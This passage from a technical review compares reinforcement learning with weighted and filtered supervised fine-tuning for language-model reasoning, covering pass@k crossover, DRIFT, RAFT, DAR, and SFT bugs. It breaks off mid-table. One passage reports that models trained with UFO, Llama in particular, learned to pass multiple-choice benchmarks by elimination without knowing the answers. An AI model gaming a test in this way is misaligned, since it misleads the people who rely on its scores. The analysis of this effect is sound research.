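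However, the loss was small early in training. Of the six RL algorithms compared, three slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test problems, and all six did so on the MATH500 benchmark. These runs had no KL penalty. Adding one with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, although a penalty might be expected to protect the base model's rarer solutions.

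Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL makes existing solutions more likely without creating new ones. But a model trained on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model throughout the measured range. SFT can thus supply answers that the base model can't produce in practice, if there is a better model to copy. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer RL training would also supply such answers.

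### When first-try gains must cost something

Liu offers an explanation for the crossover in the same model that gave the tilt over shared strategies, where each strategy has a fixed success rate on each prompt. The theorem assumes that each strategy has some prompts that only it can solve. An update that raises pass@1 makes some strategies more likely and, because probabilities add up to one, must make others less likely. It therefore lowers success on the prompts that only those other strategies can solve.

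Suppose strategy A works half the time on 80% of prompts, and strategy B works half the time on the other 20%. The base policy uses A 90% of the time. Their average success rates are 0.4 and 0.1, so a tilt of strength 10 multiplies the odds of choosing A by exp(3), or about 20. Pass@1 rises from 37.0% to 39.8%. Pass@64 falls from 99.2% to 83.2%, because the policy now almost never uses B.

It isn't enough for each strategy to be the best one on some prompts. In Liu's counterexample, three strategies have the following success rates:

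| Prompt | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

A policy that uses strategy 1 with probability 0.6 and strategy 2 with probability 0.4 succeeds on three prompts at rates of 0.96, 0.94 and 0.5. Switching entirely to strategy 3 raises the last two rates to 0.96 and 1.0 and leaves the first unchanged. Liu proves that improving some prompts without hurting any others is impossible exactly when every prompt can be given a positive weight such that all strategies have the same weighted success.

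RL can lower the success rate on some prompts without average pass@k falling below the base model's at large k. To derive such a crossover, Liu also assumes that only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest prompts. RL makes these strategies rarer, and prompts with very low success rates determine pass@k when k is large. If a generally successful strategy can also solve the hardest prompts, the RL model may stay ahead at every k.

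Liu checks the theory against published results for Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH. GRPO's lead over the base model shrinks from 14.9 points at one attempt to 3.0 at 64, and at 256 GRPO trails by 0.8. The first and last figures equal the differences at step 150 in Yue and colleagues' run, so Liu's figures probably come from the same data and are not independent confirmation.

The theorem depends heavily on the policy using the same mix of strategies for every prompt. An experiment in *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) suggests that real models can do better. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model two ways to solve arithmetic problems with relabelled numbers. Working forwards suits problems that ask for the result of a series of operations, while working backwards suits problems that ask for the starting number. After SFT on both methods, the model chose between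 them at random. After GRPO, it matched the method to the problem, and accuracy on harder problems rose to at least 95% for both types. In Liu's model, a shift towards either method would have raised accuracy on one type and lowered it on the other.

Models that had learned only one method levelled off at 50–60% overall, with almost no progress on the type of problem that method didn't suit. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method emerge during RL, which supports Yue and colleagues' conclusion. But RL did reduce mistakes within a method when the RL problems were harder than the SFT problems. Liu's model assumes that each strategy's success rates stay fixed, which rules out such improvement, so its conclusion that RL cannot extend what a model can solve follows partly from that assumption.

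### Longer training and sharpening

In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues argue that prolonged RL expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of the base model. Yinuo Liu, who proved the theorem, suggests that both findings can be right, because the crossover depends on which strategies solve the hardest prompts. This is plausible, but the published pass@k curves that Yinuo Liu examines don't show which strategies those are. Training length alone can't explain the difference, since pass@256 kept falling in Yue and colleagues' longer runs.

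Mittal and colleagues investigate a related claim, that RL merely sharpens the base model's distribution. Sharpening replaces π₀ with π₀^α, renormalised, where α > 1. This makes likely answers more likely without using any information about which ones are correct, so it helps only when the model's most likely answers tend to be right. In the four-answer example, α = 2 gives probabilities of 0.685, 0.247, 0.062 and 0.007, so success falls from 20% to about 7%.

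They used RL both to maximise correctness and to maximise the answer's probability under the base model, which is the extreme form of sharpening. The table gives percentages for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on two mathematics competitions.

| Training | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 45.6 | 9.4 | 21.1 |
| Sharpening, best checkpoint | 35.4 | 60.0 | 13.6 | 30.0 |
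| Sharpening, final checkpoint | 12.0 | 23.3 | 4.9 | 10.0 |
| Correctness reward, final checkpoint | 40.9 | 66.7 | 16.6 | 32.2 |

Sharpening eventually collapsed because it favours short answers. Every extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability, so the model learned to stop early. When Mittal and colleagues trained a smaller model on answers of fixed length, its final score on MATH500 was 60.0%, compared with 19.6% without the fixed length.

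Sharpening did well in some comparisons. On the same benchmark, beam search, which looks for high-probability answers without training, brought that smaller model to 69.2%, compared with 66.9% for RL on correctness. But on the harder competitions, the correctness reward gave clearly higher pass@1.

These results show that rewarding correctness does more than make a model confident. They don't show that RL creates new solutions, because the exponential tilt uses the reward only to reweight answers the base model can already give. The gains in pass@16 don't show this either, because sharpening also raised pass@16 substantially, and Yue and colleagues often needed far more than 16 attempts before the base model caught up.

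### Preparing a model for RL

If RL can learn only from successes that it samples, the SFT stage before it should keep useful answers within reach. Malladi and colleagues measure this with a coverage profile:

Cov_N = P( q(y | x) / π(y | x) ≥ N )

Here q is the distribution of the example answers and π is the model. Cov_N is the probability that an answer drawn from q is at least N times as likely under q as under π, and lower values are better. The probability in Chatterjee and Diaconis's error bound has the same form, with the RL target in place of q.

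Ordinary SFT keeps raising the probability of answers the model already gives often, which can take probability away from other good answers. TailSFT records each example's loss under the initial model. In every batch, it leaves out the examples whose loss has fallen most since the start and trains on the rest.

Malladi and colleagues tested TailSFT on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, with 18 combinations of training data and benchmark. It gave a higher pass@16 than ordinary SFT in 15 of them, but its effect on pass@1 was mixed. They then ran GRPO starting from the TailSFT models and from the ordinary SFT models. The table shows results on the coding benchmark MBPP+ after SFT on one of the datasets.

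| SFT method | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@16 before RL | Pass@1 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.0 | 74.7 | 69.6 |
| TailSFT | 51.4 | 78.8 | 73.5 |

The TailSFT model had the lower pass@1 before RL but the higher one afterward. The same happened with the other two coding datasets. In all five comparisons, three in coding and two in mathematics, TailSFT led to a higher pass@1 after RL, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. The main runs sampled only four answers per prompt, so broad coverage may have mattered more than it would in runs that sample dozens.

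## What happened when supervised training replaced reinforcement learning?

In direct comparisons, mostly on models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, supervised training on a model's own answers has come close to RL and sometimes beaten it. Most of the supervised methods that did well replaced only RL's loss and still sampled new answers from the latest model. DRIFT, by Mu and colleagues, instead samples once from the base policy and then runs weighted SFT on that fixed dataset.

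### One batch of conversations

Mu and colleagues chose a task in which the model gets up to five attempts at a problem. After each wrong attempt it receives a fixed message telling it to think again, and the conversation ends at the first correct answer. They sampled 16 conversations from the base policy for each mathematics problem in the training set, then trained for 200 steps of 128 examples each.

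A conversation that succeeds on attempt L has a return of 0.9^(L−1), minus a penalty for repeating the same answer. Its weight in training is exp(return/β), normalised within each prompt, with β = 0.1. A conversation that succeeds on the first attempt therefore gets 31 times the weight of one that succeeds on the fifth without repeating an answer, and about 22,000 times the weight of one that fails with five different answers.

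The main comparison is with UFO, an online RL method that also trains on up to five attempts. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within five attempts, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.4 | 48.1 | 64.8 |
| SFT on the same conversations, unweighted | 54.9 | 50.0 | 65.6 |
| UFO (online RL) | 60.2 | 56.1 | 67.9 |
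| DRIFT | 60.5 | 55.6 | 68.3 |

DRIFT and UFO score within half a point of each other on all three models, which is too close to rank them. Changing the result on just three of the 198 questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, can move the average by a quarter of a point.

Three of the six benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a model can find the right answers by elimination. The model learns after every attempt whether it was right, and a GPQA question has four options, so a model that never repeated an answer would score 100% without knowing any science. Mu and colleagues observe that UFO strongly discourages repetition and that Llama in particular learned to guess by elimination. DRIFT leads UFO on the three mathematics benchmarks by 1.0 points on the smaller Qwen model and 1.3 on Llama, while UFO leads on the multiple-choice tests by 0.3 points on Qwen and 2.2 on Llama.

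Removing DRIFT's penalty for repetition lowers the 3-billion-parameter model's average from 60.5 to 58.0, which is below UFO's, with the largest drop on GPQA. When all 16 conversations for a prompt fail, their weights still average 1, so DRIFT trains on wrong answers, and the penalty favours those from conversations that tried different things.

#### How much do the weights contribute?

The unweighted baseline is the same method with every weight set to 1, so the 5.6-point gap on both the smaller Qwen model and Llama measures what the weights add. Even this baseline filters its data somewhat, because DRIFT includes failures in its training examples only from the fifth attempt.

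The weights reduce the influence of those failures and also favour early successes. A run that dropped the failures and weighted everything else equally would separate the two effects. The nearest comparison is a version of STaR that samples from the current model and trains on second attempts that correct a wrong first one. It averaged 55.1 on the smaller Qwen model and 52.5 on Llama, but it used only two attempts.

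Mu and colleagues got their best results at β = 0.1. Larger values reweighted the data less and gave smaller gains from repeated attempts, while smaller values concentrated the weights too much and made training less stable. Sampling fewer conversations per problem also worsened the results. A small group is more likely to contain only successes or only failures, which leaves the weights nearly equal and the result close to unweighted SFT.

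DRIFT also compared training on only the last attempt with applying a conversation's weight to every attempt, as in the derivation. On MATH500, the every-attempt version reached lower accuracy and trained less smoothly. Because the version closer to the theory did worse, the results are better evidence for DRIFT's recipe than for the equivalence that inspired it.

#### Cost and coverage

DRIFT's advantage is that it uses less GPU time. Mu and colleagues measured the total, including the time to generate conversations. Allowing more attempts made UFO much slower, because UFO generates new conversations for every update, but added little to DRIFT's time.

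DRIFT can only make behaviour more common if it already appears in the sampled conversations. To partly address this, Mu and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model for 100 steps, sampled new conversations from it, then trained it for another 100 steps. The average rose from 60.5 to 61.2. Using UFO, an online RL method, for the second 100 steps instead raised it to 62.5, a larger gain than from refreshing the data once.

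Mu and colleagues limit their claims to short conversations with a reliable checker and fixed feedback. Human users give less predictable feedback, and longer tasks make it harder to tell which step led to the result.

### Filtering fresh samples

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared RL with RAFT, a simpler supervised method that repeats filtered SFT over many rounds. In each round, the current model writes four answers to each of 1,024 mathematics problems. RAFT discards the wrong answers, runs SFT on the rest and starts the next round from the updated model.

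The comparison also included RAFT++, which adds PPO's probability ratios and clipping to RAFT. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers sampled per problem.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

On Qwen, plain RAFT nearly matched PPO but finished 4.0 points behind GRPO. RAFT++, which adds importance sampling ratios and clipping, closed almost all of that gap. The ratios matter because RAFT makes more than one update per batch, so later updates train on samples from an earlier version of the model. Using the ratios without clipping did worse than plain RAFT, probably because a few extreme ratios dominated some updates.

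Unsurprisingly, RAFT++ comes close to GRPO, since the two methods follow similar gradients on average, on data from the same kind of source. RAFT++ gives a correct answer an advantage of 1 and a wrong one 0. GRPO also subtracts a baseline, which doesn't change the expected gradient, and divides by the standard deviation, which made little difference in Xiong and colleagues' tests.

RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but slowed after about 100 rounds as its answers became less varied, and then fell behind. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the lack of negative examples in its training. Letting probabilities rise by 28% before clipping, instead of 20%, kept the answers more varied and improved RAFT++ late in training on Llama.

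#### Shorter reasoning

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, applied the same idea to models that reason well but at great length. Other developers had tried to shorten the reasoning by adding length terms, often complicated ones, to GRPO's reward. Zhao and colleagues gave an answer a reward of 1 if it was correct and no longer than a fixed limit, and 0 otherwise.

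The paper then simplifies GRPO by dropping the KL penalty, on the grounds that a program can check both correctness and length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, which can magnify differences between answers that are nearly equally good. This leaves SFT on the current model's own correct and concise answers. If each update uses fresh samples from the current model, this is the policy gradient for a 0/1 reward without a baseline, so it could also be called a simple form of RL.

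They trained two Qwen models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the output of its reasoning model R1. The table gives accuracy and average answer length over five mathematics benchmarks. L1 and LASER are two of the RL methods they compared.

| Method | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.0 | 10,178 | 73.3 | 8,199 |
| L1 | 57.8 | 2,268 | 67.3 | 2,356 |
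| LASER | 59.8 | 4,909 | 72.8 | 3,660 |
| On-policy SFT | 59.9 | 2,186 | 72.8 | 2,454 |

On-policy SFT cut answer length by 70–80% with almost no loss of accuracy. L1 produced answers of similar length but lost 6 points of accuracy on the larger model, while LASER stayed accurate but produced longer answers. On-policy SFT also roughly halved the memory and time needed per training step.

The comparison is between whole recipes with different rewards, so it can't show that the supervised loss itself caused the improvement. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same length limit also did very well with an RL objective. They attribute their method's success mainly to on-policy data.

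This task also suits filtering, because the models already solved most of the problems and their correct answers varied in length. Training made short solutions more common but hardly changed the share of problems solved at least once in several attempts, which went from 73.5% to 73.6% on the smaller model.

### Weighting fresh samples

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, combine exponential weights with new samples in every round. Another language model grades each answer with a number. The objective has two KL penalties, one towards the fixed base policy π₀ and one towards π_t, the policy that wrote the latest samples. If β is the weight of the first penalty and κ the weight of the second, the best policy for the round is

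π_new(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/(β+κ)) · π_t(y)^(κ/(β+κ)) · exp( A(y)/(β+κ) )

Here ∝ means equal after normalising. This is an exponential tilt of a geometric average of the two policies. To train towards it with samples from π_t, Direct Advantage Regression (DAR) multiplies each answer's SFT loss by

( π₀(y)/π_t(y) )^(β/(β+κ)) · exp( A(y)/(β+κ) )

The first factor lowers the weight of an answer that is already much more likely than under the base policy. If rewards stay fixed and every round reaches its optimum, the log-ratio between the policy and the base converges to r(y)/β plus a constant. The limit is therefore the base policy reweighted by exp(r(y)/β) and normalized, and κ affects only the speed of convergence. With κ = β, each round halves the log-ratio's remaining distance to its limit.

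The working algorithm departs from this by dividing the advantages by their standard deviation, which changes the effective β, and by capping the weights so that large exponentials don't destabilise training.

He et al. tested DAR on summarising Reddit posts and on giving helpful and harmless replies. The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-4-Turbo preferred the model's text to a reference text, averaged over three runs. RLOO is the policy gradient with the leave-one-out baseline.

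| Method | Summaries | Summary length (characters) | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 65.9 | 146 | 72.9 | 82.2 |
| RLOO | 80.2 | 162 | 88.3 | 84.6 |
| SFT on best-of-n | 98.1 | 409 | 88.3 | 84.4 |
| DAR | 98.3 | 250 | 92.7 | 85.8 |

DAR has the highest win rate on all three tasks, but its large lead in summarising may be partly due to length. Both supervised methods wrote much longer summaries than the RL methods, and a judge may prefer a longer summary because it includes more. Length doesn't explain all the results, since on the helpfulness task an online version of DPO averaged 654 characters per reply and scored lower than DAR, which averaged 362.

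PPO also looks like a weak baseline. On summaries, it scored slightly below ordinary DPO, which learned from a fixed dataset, and PPO's results varied by about 5 points between runs. RLOO is the better RL baseline, and DAR beat it by 4.3 points on helpfulness and 1.3 on harmlessness.

The simpler supervised method, SFT on the best of several samples, nearly tied with DAR on summaries and matched RLOO on the other two tasks. The exponential weights made a clear difference only on helpfulness.

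### A test too small to separate the methods

Fan gave several methods the same budget for generation and training. The student was Qwen3-4B, which first received a warm-up from the larger Qwen3-14B. On 256 held-out mathematics problems, the results were:

| Model | Correct out of 256 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 83 |
| After the warm-up | 91 |
| GRPO | 97 |
| SFT on answers only | 100 |
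| Reward-weighted context distillation | 106 |

The top method trains on the student's own output, unlike the weighted SFT derived earlier, which uses the base policy's samples. The top method also learns from the 14-billion-parameter teacher, so its lead over GRPO may be partly due to the teacher.

The reward-weighted method's lead over the best standard method could easily be chance. Fan gives a 95% interval of −5.5 to +6.25 percentage points for the gap. (The middle of this interval is about 0.4 points, but 106 and 100 correct answers differ by 2.3 points, so the figures may come from different calculations.) Narrowing the interval to ±2 points would take about 2,200 problems. Fan ran each method once. In a second test, on 64 problems with a larger token limit, the reward-weighted method got 24 correct, SFT got 23 and GRPO got 22.

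The interval includes leads of several points for either method, so the test can't establish that they perform equally. But a very large advantage for GRPO is unlikely in this setting.

Fan also shows how an unsuitable setup can make such a comparison meaningless. With Qwen's thinking mode on and a limit of 1,024 tokens, the checker could read an answer in only 0.6% of outputs. On 99.2% of prompts, every sample earned the same reward, so neither weighted SFT nor GRPO would have had much to learn from. Turning thinking off and doubling the limit raised the share of outputs with a readable answer to 84.6% and lowered the share of prompts with identical rewards to 60%.

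### Faults in the SFT baselines

A series of published papers reported that mixed-policy methods, which combine a stronger model's solutions with samples from the model being trained in one stage of training, gave better results than SFT followed by RL. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found that two software bugs had weakened SFT in these comparisons.

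The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. When a batch is too big for the GPU's memory, the software splits it into micro-batches and adds up their gradients before updating the model. If the user kept the optimiser's data in ordinary memory instead of on the GPU, DeepSpeed passed on only the gradient of the first micro-batch, so the rest of the batch had no effect. DeepSpeed's developers introduced this error in September 2024 and have since accepted a fix from Limozin and colleagues.

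The second bug was in how the loss was averaged. SFT should weight every answer token in a batch equally, but several training programs computed the mean loss of each mini-batch and then averaged those means. If one mini-batch has 100 answer tokens and another has 900, each token in the first gets nine times the weight of a token in the second.

Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately and together on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and averaged the results over six benchmarks.

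| Version of SFT | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both bugs present | 48.3 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| Independent software without either bug | 53.8 |

The bugs lowered SFT's score by 5.7 points, which is more than the gains reported for many new methods. Settings mattered almost as much. One of the mixed-policy papers used a learning rate ten times lower for its SFT baseline. Reproducing that baseline gave a score of 48.3, compared with 53.8 with better settings.

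When SFT was done properly, the ranking of the methods changed. The next table covers only mathematics benchmarks, six for Qwen and five for Llama.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| Best mixed-policy method | 53.2 | 21.5 |

SFT followed by RL led the mixed-policy methods by 3.8 points on Qwen and 22.2 on Llama. The larger gap on Llama is probably due to coverage. Llama had seen little mathematical reasoning in pretraining, so the mixed-policy methods began with almost no reward to learn from, whereas the RL stage after SFT began with a success rate of about 60% on the training problems.

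The size of the Llama gap is less certain than its direction because the best mixed-policy score for Llama comes from the original paper, which used a different prompt format. Limozin and colleagues point out that a mixed-policy method might still help if it started from a properly trained SFT model, which none of those papers tried.

#### What RL added after sound SFT

The corrected results give evidence both for and against replacing RL with SFT. Published comparisons may have made SFT look worse than it is, and the DeepSpeed bug could have affected work far beyond these papers. But RL still added 4.8 points on Qwen and 9.8 on Llama after the corrections. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, it raised Qwen's average from 52.4 to 59.9. Most of that gain came from GPQA, where the model scored 24.6% after SFT, about what random guessing would give, and 40.6% after RL.

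With a higher learning rate, 50 steps of RL raised Qwen's score to 55.6 and achieved about 70% of the improvement from 500 steps. SFT plus this short RL stage took 3.6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Two mixed-policy methods, LUFFY and ReLIFT, took 6.7 × 10¹⁹ and 8.8 × 10¹⁹, respectively.

In these experiments, RL further improved models that had already been trained with SFT on another model's solutions. Every second stage used GRPO, so the experiments don't test whether RAFT or weighted SFT could have produced the same gain. RAFT++ might have produced much of it, since it came close to GRPO on the same Qwen model.

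### Does a better SFT score mean a better final model?

If RL follows SFT, the SFT model's score can be a poor predictor of the score after RL. In the earlier experiments, GIFT on Qwen and TailSFT on coding both scored slightly below ordinary SFT before RL and clearly above it afterwards.

Mu and colleagues found another misleading score when they used 100 steps of SFT as a warm-up for 100 steps of UFO. Compared with 200 steps of UFO alone, this raised the average on mathematics, the subject of the training data, from 48.5 to 50.1, but lowered the average on the multiple-choice tests from 71.8 to 66.6. Using DRIFT for the warm-up avoided that drop.

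Limozin and colleagues found that fixing the bugs improved the SFT score, and that RL from the corrected model started at a higher reward and finished at a higher score. They saw no reversal, but the two findings are compatible. Repairing a faulty optimiser improves the model in general, while choosing between two working versions of SFT may trade first-attempt accuracy for a wider range of answers, which RL can then use.

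In the GIFT and TailSFT experiments, success over several attempts was a better predictor. It was still imperfect, since GIFT also finished well ahead on Llama, where it had no clear lead on that measure.

### Replacing RL or copying it

The solutions that Limozin and colleagues used for SFT came from DeepSeek-R1, which had been trained with large-scale RL. SFT on such solutions passes some of the benefits of RL to another model. The developer of the second model avoids generating and grading samples during training, but the approach depends on someone having already run RL.

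The work on shorter reasoning also depends on RL, though less visibly. Zhao and colleagues started from models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, so the reasoning their supervised method shortened came originally from R1's RL stage. The case that supervised training replaced RL is stronger for RAFT, because Xiong and colleagues started from models that had not gone through that stage of training on R1's solutions, and trained each model only on its own correct answers.

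Copying a weaker teacher can also lower a stronger student to about the teacher's level. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) started with a 7-billion-parameter student that scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 and a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 51.3% after RL. They trained the student with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. The student's score fell to about 50%.

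### Transferring what RL changed

Feng and colleagues propose copying the change that RL made to the teacher, leaving aside the rest of its behaviour. Let π_T be the small teacher after RL and π_R the same model before it. For each answer, they compute

Δ(y) = log π_T(y) − log π_R(y)

This is the inverted formula from the derivation of DPO. If RL brought the teacher to its regularised optimum, Δ equals the reward divided by the teacher's β, plus a constant for the prompt. Feng and colleagues use Δ as the reward for the larger student, with a KL penalty of weight α towards the student's own starting policy π_S. The student's target is then

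π(y) ∝ π_S(y) · ( π_T(y)/π_R(y) )^(1/α)

In the four-answer example, RL at β = 0.5 raises the small teacher's success rate from 20% to 65%, which multiplies its odds by 7.4. Suppose a larger student already succeeds 80% of the time. Applying the teacher's change at α = 1 raises the student's odds from 4 to 29.6, for a success rate of 97%, whereas copying the teacher would lower its success rate to 65%.

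In practice, Direct On-Policy Distillation works token by token. The student writes an answer, and at each position the method compares the teacher's probabilities for the student's top candidate tokens before and after RL. It then raises the student's probability of choosing the tokens that RL made more likely. The method credits each token only for the log-ratio of its own two probabilities, not for its effect on later tokens, so it approximates the target for whole answers.

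The teacher scored 28.5% on AIME 2024 and 24.0% on AIME 2025 before RL, and 51.3% and 37.5% after it. The same teacher pair improved three students:

| Student | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | AIME 2025 before | AIME 2025 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

The last two students were already better than the teacher on both tests. Feng and colleagues tried a second pair of teachers, with different training data, on two students, and both students improved too.

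#### What the transfer costs

The transfer to Qwen3-1.7B took about four hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 32 GPU-hours, not counting the teacher's RL. In a separate experiment, Feng and colleagues themselves ran RL on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which took about 160 hours on 32 GPUs, or 5,120 GPU-hours. The same number of RL steps on the 7-billion-parameter model took twice as long.

Training the small model and transferring the change therefore took about half as much compute as RL on the large model, and it gave better accuracy for the same number of RL steps. The saving grows if one small teacher is used for several students, or if someone has already published both versions of the teacher.

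#### Where the signal fails

The log-ratio Δ reflects everything the teacher's RL changed, including side effects. If RL stopped early or favoured common answers, Δ reflects that too. Its scale also depends on how strongly the teacher's developers trained it, so no single α suits every pair. Feng and colleagues adjust α during training, raising it when the average log-ratio on the student's text is positive and lowering it when it is negative.

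The signal becomes less reliable as the student produces text to which both versions of the teacher assign tiny probabilities, because the ratio of those probabilities can then be large without being informative. A higher average Δ did not always mean better accuracy. Longer training answers had a similar problem. In one comparison with the same number of steps, limiting answers to about 2,000 tokens gave a score of 48.8, while a limit of 6,000 gave 45.6.

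This method avoids grading answers and running RL with sparse rewards on the large model. It still needs new samples from the student and a teacher trained with RL, so it reuses an RL run, whereas DRIFT tries to avoid one.

### The comparisons side by side

Every mathematics model in the table has 8 billion parameters or fewer.

| Setting | Data source | Reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT: five attempts at a problem | One batch from the base policy | Correctness, discounted for each extra attempt, with a penalty for repetition | Within half a point of online RL on three models |
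| RAFT and RAFT++: mathematics | New samples every round, correct ones only | Correct or wrong | RAFT is 4.0 points behind GRPO on Qwen, RAFT++ 0.2 behind |
| On-policy SFT: shorter reasoning | New samples, correct and concise ones only | 1 if correct and within the length limit | 70–80% shorter answers with accuracy nearly unchanged |
| DAR: summaries and chat | New samples every round, weighted | Scores from another language model | Ahead of PPO and RLOO, though differences in length complicate the summary results |
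| Fan's matched-budget test: mathematics | Student's samples plus a larger teacher, for the top method | Correct or wrong | 106 correct against 97 for GRPO, too close to separate |
| SFT, then GRPO: mathematics | DeepSeek-R1's solutions, then the model's own samples | Correct or wrong in the RL stage | RL adds 4.8 points on Qwen and 9.8 on Llama after sound SFT |
| Direct On-Policy Distillation: mathematics | Student's new samples | Log-ratio of a small teacher after and before RL | Gains of 3 to 10 points on AIME, at about half the cost of RL on the large model when the teacher's RL counts |

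## What does online reinforcement learning add when the target is the same?

Weighted SFT and regularised RL have the same optimum, so any lasting difference between them must come from limited data, imperfect training, or a dataset with a different target. Researchers have offered four main explanations for RL's remaining advantage: judging answers may be easier to learn than writing them, wrong answers may carry information that filtering discards, training on fresh samples may keep the model close to its base policy, and RL may generalise better to unfamiliar problems.

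### Judging an answer is easier than writing one

The advantage of online RL is most puzzling for human preferences. Fitting a reward model to the recorded choices and then running RL against it online works better than fitting the policy directly to those choices, as DPO does offline. The reward model contains no information that the choices lacked, so it seems the extra step shouldn't help.

Swamy and colleagues prove that online reinforcement learning adds nothing under ideal conditions. The inverted formula pairs every policy with a reward, β log(π/π₀), up to a constant for each prompt. If the reward model can represent the rewards paired with policies the network can represent, and no others, then fitting a reward and converting it into its optimal policy searches the same set of candidates as fitting a policy directly. Both methods select the candidate that makes the recorded choices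 most likely, so they produce the same policy. The proof assumes perfect optimisation and a network that can represent the best-fitting policies.

Swamy and colleagues then tested the prediction on summarising Reddit posts, using the Pythia family of small open models. To keep the two routes comparable, they used the DPO loss for both and started the reward model from the same SFT model as the policy. For the online route, they sampled 25 summaries of each post from the model about to be trained, ranked them with the reward model, and used the best and worst as a pair. The figures in the table come from a later version of the paper and give the percentage of cases in which GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to a human-written one.

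| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the SFT model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online training scores about six points higher when both methods start from the same SFT model and take the same number of gradient steps. It uses only a single round of sampling, so the advantage can't depend on refreshing the data after every update.

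Several familiar explanations also fail to account for the gap. Both routes used the same penalty for leaving the starting policy, so better regularisation cannot fully explain it. Nor can extra samples making the optimisation easier, because nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly changed the win rate. Swamy and colleagues also tested whether the gap arises because reward models can use more varied data than policies can. They replaced the human comparisons with a narrow set, in which GPT-4o ranked pairs of summaries from the SFT model, and online training still improved on the offline model.

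Reward models picked better summaries than DPO policies when each chose the best of up to 25 samples unlike the training data. But they were also more accurate on held-out pairs similar to that data. This second advantage needs a separate explanation, because both networks had the same starting point and the same data.

#### The generation-verification gap

The explanation that held up in their tests is that, for many tasks, a rule for recognising good answers is simpler than a rule for producing them. Checking a route through a maze only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to specify the right turn in every cell. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data, so the reward model can learn a simple reward, and RL then finds the corresponding policy. Offline training has to learn the policy from the comparisons alone, and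 the policy's token probabilities encode soft values, each of which depends on all the ways the answer could continue.

In support of this, selecting among a 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model worked almost as well as selecting with a 6.9-billion-parameter one. But making the policy larger clearly improved the summaries.

If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Two-word summaries take little planning, and with them an online round after offline DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. Swamy and colleagues also tried ROUGE-L as the reward, which measures how many words match a reference summary in the same order. Neither the policy nor the reward model has access to the reference, and a judge who knew it could write the best summary by copying it. With this reward, the online round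 changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second offline pass raised it to 0.358.

The two-word result is the better evidence. A reward model that isn't given the reference summary is likely to rank summaries badly, and training on bad rankings shouldn't help whichever explanation is correct.

The argument applies to rewards that a model has to learn from examples. When a program checks the answers, RL and weighted SFT both use the same program, and neither needs a learned verifier. The generation-verification gap is therefore a reason to sample and grade answers instead of fitting recorded preferences directly, but not a reason to prefer GRPO to weighted or filtered SFT on the same graded samples.

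### What a wrong answer adds

Filtered SFT discards wrong answers, while GRPO gives them negative weights. To see what a negative weight does, take a table of logits and one sampled answer y with weight c. A gradient step of size η changes the logits by

- η c (1 − π(y)) for the sampled answer y
- −η c π(y′) for every other answer y′

When c is negative, the sampled answer's logit falls and the logits of all the other answers rise, with the most likely of them rising most. The table shows one step in the four-answer example with η = 1.

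| Answer | Before | After penalising answer 1 | After rewarding answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.324 | 0.328 |
| 2 (wrong) | 0.30 | 0.433 | 0.241 |
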